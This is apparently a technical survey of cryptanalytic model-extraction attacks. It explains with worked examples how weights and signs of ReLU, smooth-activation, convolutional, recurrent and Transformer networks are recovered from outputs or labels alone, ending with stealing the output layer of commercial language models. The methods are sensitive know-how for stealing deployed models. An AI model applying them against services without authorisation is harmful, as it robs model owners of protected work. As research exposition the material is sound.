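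Take a classifier with three inputs that answers "cat" if this score is positive and "dog" otherwise:

g(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) + ReLU(x₃ − x₁) − 3

N denotes the neuron with weights (2, −1, 1). The other ReLU is a second neuron, and the term x₁ + x₂ comes from a third neuron that is on for every input used here.

The attacker starts with one "cat" input and one "dog" input and repeatedly halves the distance between them to reach the boundary, say at (1, 2, −2). Finding another boundary point close by gives a direction to follow, say (1, −1, 0). The boundary runs straight in this direction as far as (2, 1, −2). Past that point, the network labels every input on the same line "cat", because N has switched on and the boundary has bent. Therefore, (2, 1, −2) is a dual point.

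Next, the attacker measures each flat piece's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. On the first piece, after raising x₁ by 0.1, the attacker has to lower x₂ by 0.1 to return to the boundary, and changing x₃ has no effect, so the normal is (1, 1, 0). Beyond the bend, after raising x₁ by 0.02, the attacker has to raise x₂ by 0.07 or lower x₃ by about 0.047, so the normal is (7, −2, 3). A second search finds another of N's dual points, in a region where the second neuron is on.

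| Dual point | Normal where N is off | Normal where N is on |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −2) | (1, 1, 0) | (7, −2, 3) |
| (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | (6, −2, 4) |

In both rows the normals differ by (6, −3, 3), which is three times N's weights. The attacker can't subtract them directly, though, because labels reveal only a normal's direction, not its length. For example, (7, −2, 3) and (14, −4, 6) describe the same flat piece.

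Whatever the lengths of the two normals, N's weight vector must lie in the plane that contains them. A vector (a, b, c) lies in the first row's plane if a − b − 3c = 0, and in the second row's plane if a + b − c = 0. Adding the equations gives a = 2c, and then b = −c. The planes meet in the line through (2, −1, 1), which gives N's direction. N's input is zero at the first dual point, so 2·2 − 1 − 2 + bias = 0 and the bias is −1. As in the raw-output attacks, this signature might have the wrong sign.

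With four or more inputs, a line shared by two planes is good evidence that both dual points belong to the same neuron, because two unrelated planes through zero normally meet only at zero. This test doesn't work with three inputs, since any two different planes through zero then meet in a line, even if the dual points belong to different neurons.

### The first label-only attack on hidden layers

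At Asiacrypt 2024, Chen and colleagues published the first attack designed to recover a functionally equivalent ReLU network from labels. They studied patterns of which neurons are on and off. In the example, a piece of the boundary where only N was on would have the normal (2, −1, 1). They showed that for a network with n neurons, n + 1 well-chosen patterns contain enough information to determine all the parameters.

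Their largest networks had about 100,000 parameters, and the attack took several hours on a single processor core. However, Carlini and colleagues point out that no network had more than four hidden neurons. With so few neurons, a network needs at least about 25,000 inputs to reach 100,000 parameters, so nearly all the parameters must have been first-layer weights.

The computing time grows as n·2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers. With two hidden layers, this expression is about 17 million for four neurons and more than 10²³ for eight. Carlini and colleagues describe the number of queries as polynomial, but Chen and colleagues' formula for it also grows with 2ⁿ. The attack applies only to networks with a single output, which limits it to two classes.

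### Scaling up with dual points

Carlini and colleagues introduced the dual-point method in a paper they released in October 2024 and presented at Eurocrypt 2025. They claimed that the number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially, and their attack handles any number of classes. Like the 2020 attack, it recovers one layer at a time.

As with critical points, each dual point in a deeper layer reveals only some of a neuron's weights, so the attacker has to combine several. In the team's test network, a few thousand dual points were enough for the early layers, but later layers could require millions because some neurons are rarely on.

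The attacker also needs a new way to find signs, because the neuron wiggle compares changes in the scores. Carlini and colleagues start at a dual point and walk along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer makes the boundary bend again. Later neurons tend to change faster on the side where the target neuron is on, so the next bend should be closer on that side. Suppose a later neuron's input is 6 away from zero, and changes by 1.2 per step on one side and by 1 on the other. The neuron switches after five steps on the first side and six on the second. The last hidden layer has no later neurons, so there the attacker measures the distance to the boundary with another class instead.

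The team measured a ratio of about 1.2 in the middle layers. As with the wiggle, the attacker takes a majority vote over many points. Reaching 99% confidence in the sign takes about 100 votes if 65% of them are right, and about 1,000 if only 55% are.

The attack was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Finding the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, usually to a precision of 18 bits or more. Finding the signs took another 8.5 hours. All 832 signs were correct, although 13 neurons needed a second run because the first vote was too close.

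The test relied heavily on the network's known parameters. The program used these parameters to calculate the normals instead of measuring the normals through labels, and it used the true values of all earlier layers. Its search for signs also started with a set of dual points and their normals. The 16 hours exclude grouping the dual points by neuron, which would have taken weeks because the method compares every pair among about a million points. The team left a complete attack that uses only labels to future work.

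### Neurons that almost never switch

The polynomial-time claim assumes that the attacker can find enough dual points for every neuron. In October 2025, Akira Ito, Takayuki Miura and Yosuke Todo challenged this assumption in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* A neuron has dual points only where it switches between on and off, and some neurons rarely switch. Ito, Miura and Todo call a neuron persistent if it is on for almost every input and dead if it is off for almost every input.

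They trained networks with 20 layers, most of them 256 neurons wide, to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. In each layer, they looked for the neurons least likely to be on, or least likely to be off. The lowest probabilities shrank exponentially with depth. They found that a neuron's share of the dual points was proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is on. A neuron that is off for only one input in a million would therefore account for about 250,000 times fewer dual points than one that is on half the time.

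Leaving out a persistent neuron, unlike a dead one, causes errors in the calculations for the next layer. To measure these errors, Ito, Miura and Todo left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and then recovered neurons in the tenth. The error fell at first as they used more dual points, but soon levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the width.

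The exponential growth was measured on networks trained on two datasets of small images and queried with random inputs; it has not been proved for all networks. A more targeted search might find rare switches sooner. But if a neuron is on for every possible input, no search can find a dual point for it.

Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, recovers persistent neurons from the dual points of neurons in the next layer. Suppose the third neuron in the example computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 100), and a neuron in a second hidden layer has a weight of 4 on N's output n and a weight of 5 on the persistent neuron. As long as the persistent neuron is on, the input to the new neuron is

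4n + 5(x₁ + x₂ + 100) + b = 4n + 5x₁ + 5x₂ + (500 + b)

The attacker can calculate n for any input, so the new neuron's dual points reveal the ratio 4 : 5 : 5. The last two numbers give the persistent neuron's direction, and the attacker doesn't need its sign or bias.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, each neuron in the next layer reveals only a weighted sum of their weights. The attacker collects as many different sums as there are persistent neurons and uses these in place of the original weights.

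The team tested this on digit networks with one, two or 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, and recovered the space containing their weights almost exactly. Grouping the dual points is harder than before because the attacker must compare three or four at a time instead of two. The tests used dual points without measurement errors, and the team describes both its attack and the original as entirely theoretical.

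If the attacker treats 20 neurons as persistent or dead, and each leaves that state with probability at most ε, the copy is correct on at least a fraction 1 − 20ε of inputs. An attacker who accepts these rare errors can avoid the exponential search.

### Grouping the dual points faster

Carlini and colleagues grouped dual points by comparing the creases where the flat pieces meet. With d inputs, a crease has d − 2 dimensions, so each comparison involves about 2d vectors. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, released in August 2026, compares only four vectors, the two normals at each of two dual points. The two normals at a point span a plane. If both points belong to the same neuron, their planes share a line, so the four normals span at most three dimensions.

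An even faster method estimates a neuron's direction from each dual point separately and checks whether two estimates are nearly parallel. The estimates become more accurate as the number of inputs to the layer grows. Grouping 2,000 dual points this way took about a minute, compared with about 847 hours for the original method.

The researchers then tried to recover signatures using only labels, on a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They recovered the first layer's signatures in about three minutes. The second layer's took 4.2 hours, and they estimated that the original method would need about two months. In the third layer, they recovered 26 of the 64 signatures in 6.6 hours.

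They also tested the CIFAR-10 architecture that Carlini and colleagues had used, but found the dual points using gradients calculated from the known parameters. The attack took about ten and a half hours to recover all the signatures in the first layer and 238 of 256 in the second. They estimate that the original grouping method would have taken more than 90 years for the first layer alone. The paper also adapts the faster method to convolutional networks.

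### Finding signs from the normals

An attacker who knows the signatures can sometimes work out which neurons are on from a single normal. In the example, the weights of the three neurons are (2, −1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and

(7, −2, 3) = 3·(2, −1, 1) + 0·(−1, 0, 1) + 1·(1, 1, 0)

No other combination of the three gives this normal, so on this piece of the boundary the second neuron is off and the others are on. Canales-Martínez and Santos presented a label-only version of the earlier system of equations in *Extracting some layers of deep neural networks in the hard-label setting* (2025). Tang, Chen and colleagues report in *Normal Alignment* (2026) that this version usually works only for the first hidden layer, unless the network narrows enough to provide the equations needed for deeper layers.

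In September 2026, two teams independently proposed comparing the normals' directions for deeper layers. Where N is on, the normal includes a multiple of N's weights, so it usually points closer to N's direction. In the example, the normals at the first dual point make angles of about 73° with N's direction where N is off and 10° where it is on. At the second dual point, the angles are 90° and 11°. Reversing N's sign doesn't change which normal is closer to the line through N's weights, so the attacker can make this comparison before knowing the sign.

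A single comparison can be wrong. If N's outgoing weight were −0.2 instead of 3, the normal at the first dual point where N is on would be (0.6, 1.2, −0.2). That normal is about 87° from the line through N's weights, further than the other normal, which is at 73°. Both teams therefore combine the results from many dual points.

Tang and colleagues tested their version on a CIFAR-10 network with 192 inputs and eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. In layers three to seven, about 70% of the votes were correct, compared with about 53% for walking along the boundary. With walking, only 2.26% of the dual points in the last hidden layer produced a vote.

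The new method's mistakes were also easier to correct. In the seventh layer, walking got nine of the 64 signs wrong, and the most confident of these ranked 20th. An attacker would have to try 2⁴⁵ combinations to cover every possible choice of signs for that neuron and the 44 less certain ones. With the new method, the most confident mistake ranked 60th, which leaves only 2⁵, or 32, combinations.

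To avoid even this search, Tang and colleagues combined the votes with the system of equations, as Liu and colleagues had done with raw outputs. This recovered all 512 signs in the CIFAR-10 network and all 320 in a digit network. When they used the votes from walking instead, they got 469 and 296 right.

In both tests, the attacker already had the earlier layers and the unsigned signatures of the target layer. For the CIFAR-10 network, the researchers also calculated the normals from the parameters. For the digit network, they measured the normals through labels, using about 440 million queries.

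The other September paper is *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, also by Ito, Miura and Todo. They found that comparing angles directly stopped working in deeper layers of trained networks, because earlier layers stretch some directions more than others and training leaves many neurons with similar weights. They corrected for both effects and used a digit network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons to compare their method with walking. The table shows how many signs each method got right, using the same 50 dual points per neuron.

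| Hidden layer | Neurons tested | Comparing angles | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 105 |
| 3 | 128 | 128 | 85 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 80 |
| 5 | 126 | 123 | 67 |

In the fifth layer, walking did little better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues had recommended about 1,000 dual points per neuron for the middle layers, so 50 was likely to be too few for their method. The attacker again had the exact signatures and earlier layers. For walking, the attacker also had the neurons' internal states. A further check based on the system of equations corrected the four remaining errors. The new method needs no extra queries because it reuses the dual points and normals from signature recovery.

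### Complete extraction from labels

Carlini and colleagues later updated their paper with a complete extraction that used only labels. Their target network had 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, but they had constructed its weights instead of training them. The weight rows in each hidden layer were perpendicular to each other, and each neuron was on for about half of the sampled inputs. Ito, Miura and Todo argue that these properties made the signs much easier to find than in an ordinary network.

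They then carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. This required solving some problems that don't arise when the attacker already knows the earlier layers. For example, in deeper layers several dual points can lie on a single flat piece of the label boundary that looks bent only because of the earlier layers. The attacker may then mistake that piece's normal for a neuron's signature. To catch such mistakes, they compared each candidate signature with the normals they had already measured.

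They rejected neurons from later layers much as the raw-output attacks do, by checking whether the label boundary bends where a candidate's border should cross it. If some of a neuron's weights were missing, they searched for more dual points or used cross-layer extraction.

The four target networks had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons, or about 14,000 parameters each. The table shows how often the copies gave the same label as the originals on 100,000 random inputs.

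| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 98.48% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 | 99.95% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 100.00% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 95 of 96 | 99.74% |

The neurons the attack missed were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The attack recovered every hidden neuron in the network with the lowest agreement, so numerical errors are a more likely cause of the disagreement there. The random inputs were noise, not images of digits or clothing, so agreement on ordinary images may differ.

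This attack did not use the known parameters, though it kept the usual assumptions about the architecture and inputs. Collecting dual points used nearly all the queries. Each point took about 265,000, because measuring a normal requires a separate search along each of the 784 inputs. Finding the signatures from these points then took between 25 seconds and 66 minutes per network.

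## Convolutional, recurrent and smooth-activation networks

The attacks on deep networks described so far rely on the sharp bends that ReLUs create. Carlini and colleagues considered this the one fundamental assumption of the 2020 attack. Many language models use smooth activations, which have no such bends, so their hidden layers seemed impossible to recover.

### Smooth activations

The smooth activations in common use are nearly straight over most of their range. GELU multiplies the neuron's input z by the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below z. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid is also used as an activation itself, mostly in older networks. The table compares the outputs of these functions with those of the ReLU.

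| Neuron's input | −6 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| GELU | −0.000 | −0.159 | 0 | 0.841 | 6.000 |
| SiLU | −0.015 | −0.269 | 0 | 0.731 | 5.985 |
| Sigmoid | 0.002 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.998 |

All three smooth functions curve mainly near zero and are almost linear further away. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover weights and biases from networks with GELU, SiLU, SELU, sigmoid and other activations that become linear outside a narrow region. The attack compares the linear zones on either side of this region and uses higher derivatives, which measure how the slope changes.

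The earlier two-neuron example shows why both kinds of measurement reveal weights. With GELU in place of ReLU, the network is

f(x) = 3 GELU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 2 GELU(x₁ + x₂ + 5)

At (3.5, 1) the first neuron's input is 5, and at (−1.5, 1) it is −5. To three decimals, the gradients at these points are (8, −1) and (2, 2). Their difference is (6, −3), the same as in the ReLU network. The attacker only has to measure further from the border, where the function is nearly linear.

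The attacker can also measure inside the curved region. For any smooth activation σ, the matrix of second derivatives of a network with one hidden layer is

H(x) = Σ aᵢ σ″(zᵢ) wᵢwᵢᵀ

where zᵢ is neuron i's input, wᵢ its row of weights and aᵢ its outgoing weight. At (1, 1) the first neuron's input is 0 and the second's is 7, where GELU has practically no curvature. Only the first neuron contributes, and the rows of H are (9.57, −4.79) and (−4.79, 2.39). Both are multiples of (2, −1), the neuron's weights.

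A sigmoid is flat on both sides of its curved region, so an attacker learns nothing by comparing the slopes on the two sides. But if only one first-layer neuron is in its curved region, the gradient at that point is already a multiple of that neuron's row of the weight matrix, so no subtraction is needed. Asselineau and colleagues found that signatures were easier to recover with several activations than with ReLU.

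With GELU, the attacker can also recover the size of the weights, which is not possible with a ReLU network. GELU's curvature changes sign where the neuron's input is about ±1.414. Moving from (1, 1) along x₁, the attacker finds these sign changes at x₁ values of about 0.293 and 1.707. Between these points, the neuron's input changes by 2.828 while x₁ changes by 1.414, so the neuron's weight on x₁ is 2 or −2.

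The sign remains unknown because GELU(−z) = GELU(z) − z. SiLU and ReLU satisfy the same identity, which is also why the sign of a ReLU neuron is unknown. With a sigmoid, the sign doesn't matter, because flipping it turns the output s into 1 − s, and each neuron in the next layer can compensate exactly by negating one weight and adjusting its bias.

Asselineau and colleagues also showed that an attacker can identify a secret activation function. The attacker can tell some functions apart by the shape of their curvature alone. The curvature of both GELU and SiLU peaks at an input of zero and becomes negative farther out, reaching a depth of about 14% of the peak's height for GELU and about 7% for SiLU. Rescaling a neuron's weights stretches the curve but doesn't change these percentages.

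The attack doesn't require the network to use ReLU or the attacker to know the activation in advance. It still needs numerical outputs precise enough to measure derivatives, and it relies on the curved regions being narrow. An attacker can push a first-layer neuron out of its curved region by choosing larger inputs. This doesn't always work for deeper sigmoid layers, whose inputs are sums of numbers between 0 and 1.

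### Transformer blocks

In a large layer, many neurons can be in their curved regions at once. The matrix H is then a mixture of their contributions, so no single row reveals a neuron's weights. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* deals with this by measuring many mixtures. Each output of the layer combines the same matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ in different proportions, so the attacker can search for one set of directions that fits all the measurements.

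*Curvature Cryptanalysis* tests this on a feed-forward block, the two-layer network inside each Transformer block, in image classifiers that use GELU or SiLU. Each query returns every output at once, so 8,193 queries gave all the second derivatives for a block with 64 inputs. The recovered directions had an average alignment with the true ones of 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match.

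An alignment of 0.919 corresponds to an angle of about 23°, so these directions are far less accurate than the weights recovered from small ReLU networks. Still, the classifiers kept more than 92% of their original predictions with replacement blocks that held these directions fixed and had their remaining parameters fitted to further queries.

Many current language models use a gated block, which computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one through the activation, and multiplies the result by the other. Each unit computes o·SiLU(g)·u, where g is the gate, u is the other sum and o is the outgoing weight. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) recovered the parameters of such blocks by querying each input x along with −x. Because these blocks have no biases, negating x also negates g and u.

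Suppose g = 2, u = 3 and o = 1. The two outputs are 5.28 and 0.72. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 2.28. If g were −2, half the sum would be −3, but half the difference would still be 2.28. The attacker can therefore use the differences to find the sizes of the weights without knowing the gates' signs, and then use the sums to find the signs. The gates' directions come from second derivatives, as in the ungated blocks.

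Shi and Fu tested the method on blocks from open models, whose published weights let them check the results. In high-precision tests on six layers of a Qwen model, covering all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs, median errors were between 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ and 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's size. In a Llama test that varied 256 inputs, they found the directions of all 8,192 gates. With the lower-precision arithmetic that deployed models use, median errors were between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no test reproduced every stored weight.

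Both attacks on Transformer blocks require more access than the 2020 attack did. The attacker feeds numbers directly into one block and reads that block's output, whereas a customer of a language model submits text and sees only the final output of all the layers. Shi and Fu say that getting a block's responses from the model's final outputs is an unsolved problem. The attacker also knows the block's dimensions and activation function.

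### Neurons that are never off

Some activations keep the ReLU's sharp bend but let negative inputs through at a reduced slope. Leaky ReLU uses one fixed slope, such as 0.01, for negative inputs. PReLU gives each neuron its own slope, learned along with the weights. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presented the first attack on PReLU networks.

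The signature calculation needs little change. If the first neuron of the example network has a slope of 0.2 for negative inputs, its contribution to the gradient is (6, −3) on one side of its border and (1.2, −0.6) on the other. The difference, (4.8, −2.4), still gives the ratios (1, −0.5).

Finding signs is harder because the neuron affects the output on both sides, whereas the 2020 method needs a side where changing the neuron has no effect. The neuron wiggle picks the side where the output changes more, but the two changes are almost equal when the slope is close to 1. Chen and colleagues tried the wiggle on a 784-210-210-1 network in which every slope was above 0.9. It got 29 signs wrong in the first hidden layer and 48 in the second, and testing more critical points corrected none of them.

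The second layer is the network's last hidden layer, where Canales-Martínez and colleagues didn't use the wiggle even for ReLU, so the result there is less surprising than it looks. The first-layer errors probably occur because slopes near 1 make the whole network almost linear. Each neuron then has nearly the same effect at every critical point, so the same error recurs across the votes.

Chen and colleagues found the sign and the slope together. Their method works because a slope below 1 makes the neuron's effect smaller on its negative side. Suppose the next layer has a weight of 3 on a neuron with slope 0.2. The attacker can treat this neuron as two neurons, one that passes only positive inputs and one that passes only negative inputs. The next layer's weights on them are 3 and 0.6. Recovering the next layer in the usual way gives both weights up to a shared factor, which cancels in the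 ratio 0.6/3, so the attacker gets the slope of 0.2. If the attacker has the wrong sign, the larger weight appears on the negative half.

When given the correct earlier parameters, this method recovered every sign in both layers of the 784-210-210-1 network. It also lets the attacker refine the slopes along with the next layer's weights. In complete extractions of a 64-32-32-1 network, a simpler method that measured the slopes directly left an output error of up to 0.027. Splitting the neurons reduced this bound to about 10⁻⁷ and cut the queries from 2.7 million to about 410,000.

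The largest network that Chen and colleagues extracted completely was a 784-60-1 digit classifier with 47,221 parameters. The extraction took about 4.5 million queries, and the output error was at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The largest network with two hidden layers that they extracted completely had 4,421 parameters. When they gave two-layer networks 784 inputs, the refinement step failed for some neurons, so they could not recover the deeper layers. They saw the same failure in large ReLU networks.

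The PReLU attack also fails at any layer that has more neurons than the one before it. In a ReLU network, the attacker solves for only about half of a neuron's weights at each critical point. PReLU neurons are never off, so the attacker must solve for all the weights at once and needs more independent equations. The attack doesn't assume ReLU activations, but it still assumes a known architecture, the ability to query arbitrary inputs, and 64-bit arithmetic. It also requires every slope to be between 0 and 1.

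### Seeing only the top few scores

Chen and colleagues also attacked networks that return only the probabilities of the most likely classes instead of complete outputs. As in the 2016 attacks, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. That difference is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the attacker can treat it as the output of a slightly altered network and extract that network instead.

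The list of top classes changes from one input to another. If a service returns the top two classes, one end of a search line might give scores for classes 1 and 2 and the other end for classes 3 and 4. The attacker then has no common quantity whose slope they can compare. Chen and colleagues moved the two ends towards each other until their lists shared at least two classes, then searched for bends between the new ends.

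For a 784-10-10 digit classifier, limiting the attacker to the top two scores raised the number of queries from about 900,000 to 2.5 million, and the error bound stayed near 0.001. On one of the other two networks tested, the attack failed with two scores but worked with three. Returning only a few scores therefore forces the attacker to make more queries, but it is a weak defence if those scores are precise.

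### Leaky ReLU and other piecewise activations

Leaky ReLUs, which have a nonzero slope for negative inputs, can also help the attacker. Attacks on deep ReLU networks run short of independent directions because inactive neurons block changes to the network's input. Leaky ReLUs shrink these changes but still let them through.

Biswas and colleagues compared ReLU and Leaky ReLU in networks that return only labels. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic architecture, they recovered between 51 and 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU, depending on the random seed for the search, and none with ReLU. Leaky ReLU did not have this advantage in every layer or architecture.

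These results also don't show that an outsider could recover those neurons, because the experiments required much more than access to labels. The program read the network's gradients and hidden activations, and used the true weights of earlier layers to recover deeper ones. As in 2020, the attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can query arbitrary inputs. On two CIFAR-10 networks, even the finished reconstructions agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of predictions, though they did better than copies made by distillation.

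Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, attacked networks with Leaky ReLU, HardTanh, ELU and step activations, both from raw outputs and from labels, and extended the attack on PReLU networks to labels. HardTanh returns its input between −1 and 1 and is constant elsewhere, so each neuron has two parallel borders. The neuron's input differs by 2 between them, so their distance apart reveals the size of the neuron's weights.

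A step function returns only 0 or 1, so the slope is zero on both sides of a first-layer neuron's border and comparing gradients doesn't work. But the output jumps at the border, and an attacker who finds enough of these jumps can locate it. Qi and colleagues suggest that mixing several activations in one network might make it more secure. Asselineau and colleagues can identify unknown activations, so this defence can't depend on keeping the mixture secret.

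### Shared weights in convolutional networks

Take a convolutional layer that slides a filter with weights (1, −2) and bias b along a row of four pixels. Its three outputs before the ReLU are

u₁ = x₁ − 2x₂ + b

u₂ = x₂ − 2x₃ + b

u₃ = x₃ − 2x₄ + b

Sliding the filter (1, −2) across four inputs is the same as applying a fully connected layer with the rows (1, −2, 0, 0), (0, 1, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −2). The earlier attacks can in principle treat each position as a separate neuron. But the attacker has less to find, because one position reveals the weights for all three, and there is only one sign to recover for the whole filter. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights for each input channel, however large the image is.

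The repetition also makes individual neurons harder to identify. Attacks normally identify a neuron by matching signatures across critical points, but here many neurons have the same weights in different places. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) grouped the measurements by filter instead of by neuron. Together with other improvements, this made parts of their label-only attack up to about 600 times faster. They recovered LeNet-5, a digit-reading network with about 60,000 parameters, and the largest relative error in their experiments was 4.5 × 10⁻⁶.

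Sun and colleagues' attack handles average pooling, which shrinks an image by replacing small groups of neighbouring values with their averages. Averaging is linear, so it adds no bends, and the attacker can merge it with the next layer's weights. The attack does not need numerical outputs, but it still assumes ReLUs and a known architecture.

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each group, which changes what the attacker sees. Suppose that a group contains u₁ and u₂. If u₁ passes through zero while u₂ is positive, the pooled output doesn't bend, because u₂ is the larger value. The attacker therefore misses some of the ReLU's critical points. New bends appear where u₁ and u₂ are equal and the maximum switches from one to the other:

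x₁ − 2x₂ + b = x₂ − 2x₃ + b

x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃ = 0

At such a point, the gradient jumps by a multiple of (1, −3, 2), which is the difference between two shifted copies of the filter. The copies don't overlap at either end, so the first entry and the negated last entry give the filter's weights in the ratio 1 to −2. The bias cancels from the equation, so the attacker needs a ReLU critical point or another measurement to find the bias.

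### Recovering the layout as well

All these attacks on convolutional networks require the attacker to know the filter sizes, the spacing between positions and the type of pooling. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu and colleagues started with only the numbers of inputs and outputs and worked out these details from the vectors that an attack already recovers at critical points.

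The nonzero entries of the recovered vector show which pixels a neuron uses. For a 5 × 5 filter, the nonzero entries at a ReLU critical point form a 5 × 5 square, which gives the filter's size. The squares for different neurons start at different positions, and the smallest step between those positions is the stride. Many networks pad the image with zeros so that the filter can overlap the edge, which the attacker can detect because the squares near the edge are cut off. Grouping vectors with proportional entries gives the number of filters.

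A max-pooling switch involves two overlapping squares. The largest distance between the two squares, in strides, is one less than the width of the pooling window. Average pooling produces no switches, but it repeats values in blocks when the attacker extracts the next layer, and the block size gives the window size.

Critical points from deeper layers can mislead the attacker, because a deeper neuron combines several filter positions and depends on a larger patch of the image. The team filtered out these points by checking whether the nonzero entries formed the right shape and whether their ratios agreed with those at other points.

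Liu and colleagues combined this method with an existing raw-output attack and with a label-only attack on networks with max pooling. The method recovered the layout of every network they tested, including a variant of LeNet-5 with two convolutional layers. Extracting a smaller network from raw outputs took about 1.5 million queries and 159 seconds. Finding its layout took 17 seconds and used about 214,000 of these queries, all of which the parameter attack needed anyway.

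Handling an unknown architecture therefore requires little extra work in this setting, but the setting is narrow. The networks consist of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with ReLUs throughout. The attacker can submit any real numbers as inputs, and the network computes in 64-bit arithmetic. Many modern image networks have shortcuts that carry values past several layers, which the team's definition of a network excludes. An earlier raw-output attack extracted deeper networks in the style of VGG, a family of image classifiers, but it required a known architecture.

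### Weights reused over time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, that it updates after each item. With ReLUs, the update is

hₜ = ReLU(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the current item and hₜ₋₁ the previous state. The same W, U and b apply at every step. Written out in full, a network that has read 20 items has 20 layers, and an attack that works through them one by one would face all the problems of deep networks.

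In *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing inputs that make the recurrent network behave like a much shallower one. For example, if the attacker keeps every item fixed except the last, the previous state is constant and the output depends on the last item through a single hidden layer with weights W. Varying the last two items gives a network with two hidden layers, and the second layer reveals U. Making the sequence longer doesn't add more layers.

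The usual freedom to rescale neurons now causes a problem. Take a network with one hidden neuron, hₜ = ReLU(xₜ + 0.5hₜ₋₁). An attacker might recover the previous state at twice its true size, and would then find a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The two-layer network still gives the right output, because the doubled state cancels the halved weight. But the recurrent network feeds its own output into the next step, and that output isn't doubled. If the previous state is 4 and the next item is 2, the true network gives 4, while a recurrent network with a weight of 0.25 gives 3.

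The recovered neurons may also be in a different order at each of the two steps. Wei and colleagues therefore match the orders and scales before reusing the weights, which they call recurrent parameter alignment. One way to match them is to compare the input weights, since each neuron has the same row of W at every step.

Networks with several recurrent layers are harder to extract. Changing an earlier item in the input sequence affects the second layer through both its own previous state and the first layer's current state, so the attacker can't change one without the other. This interferes with the usual methods for finding signs. Wei and colleagues used the input weights they had already recovered to group the measurements and find the remaining weights and signs. They developed a separate technique for neurons that this method missed.

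The attack extracted five architectures completely, both from raw outputs and from labels. The largest had three recurrent layers. A further test with raw outputs kept the same target parameters and increased the sequence length from 20 to 1,024. The attack extends the 2020 approach beyond networks that process each input in a single pass, but it still requires ReLUs and carefully chosen inputs. It doesn't apply directly to LSTMs, the most widely used recurrent networks, because they instead use sigmoid gates that multiply signals together.

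## The output layer of commercial language models

The attacks on deep networks all work from the input towards the output, one layer at a time. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why this fails on a commercial language model. The input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't raise it by 0.001 and measure a slope. The model also contains attention and normalisation layers that the earlier attacks can't handle, and its activations usually aren't ReLUs. The model is orders of magnitude larger than any network those attacks had extracted, and the service returns its outputs with limited precision.

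Carlini and colleagues started from the last layer. In a language model, this layer is a single matrix multiplication, followed only by the softmax. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered this matrix from two of its models for less than $20, up to a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs.

### Why the last layer is exposed

For each prompt, the earlier layers produce a hidden vector g of h numbers, where h is the hidden dimension. The model then multiplies g by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

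logits = W·g

The matrix is the same for every prompt, and l is usually much larger than h. In LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, l is 32,000 and h is 8,192.

Take a model with four tokens, A to D, and a hidden dimension of 2. The rows of W are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (2, −1) for D. Three prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
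| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The attacker sees only the logits. The first two sets of logits aren't multiples of each other, so the hidden vector must have at least two numbers. The third set is 0.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. For example, the calculation for token D is 0.6·0 − 0.2·5 = −1. Every further prompt would give a combination of the first two sets, because any hidden vector of length 2 is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The number of independent sets therefore stays at two, and the attacker can conclude that h = 2.

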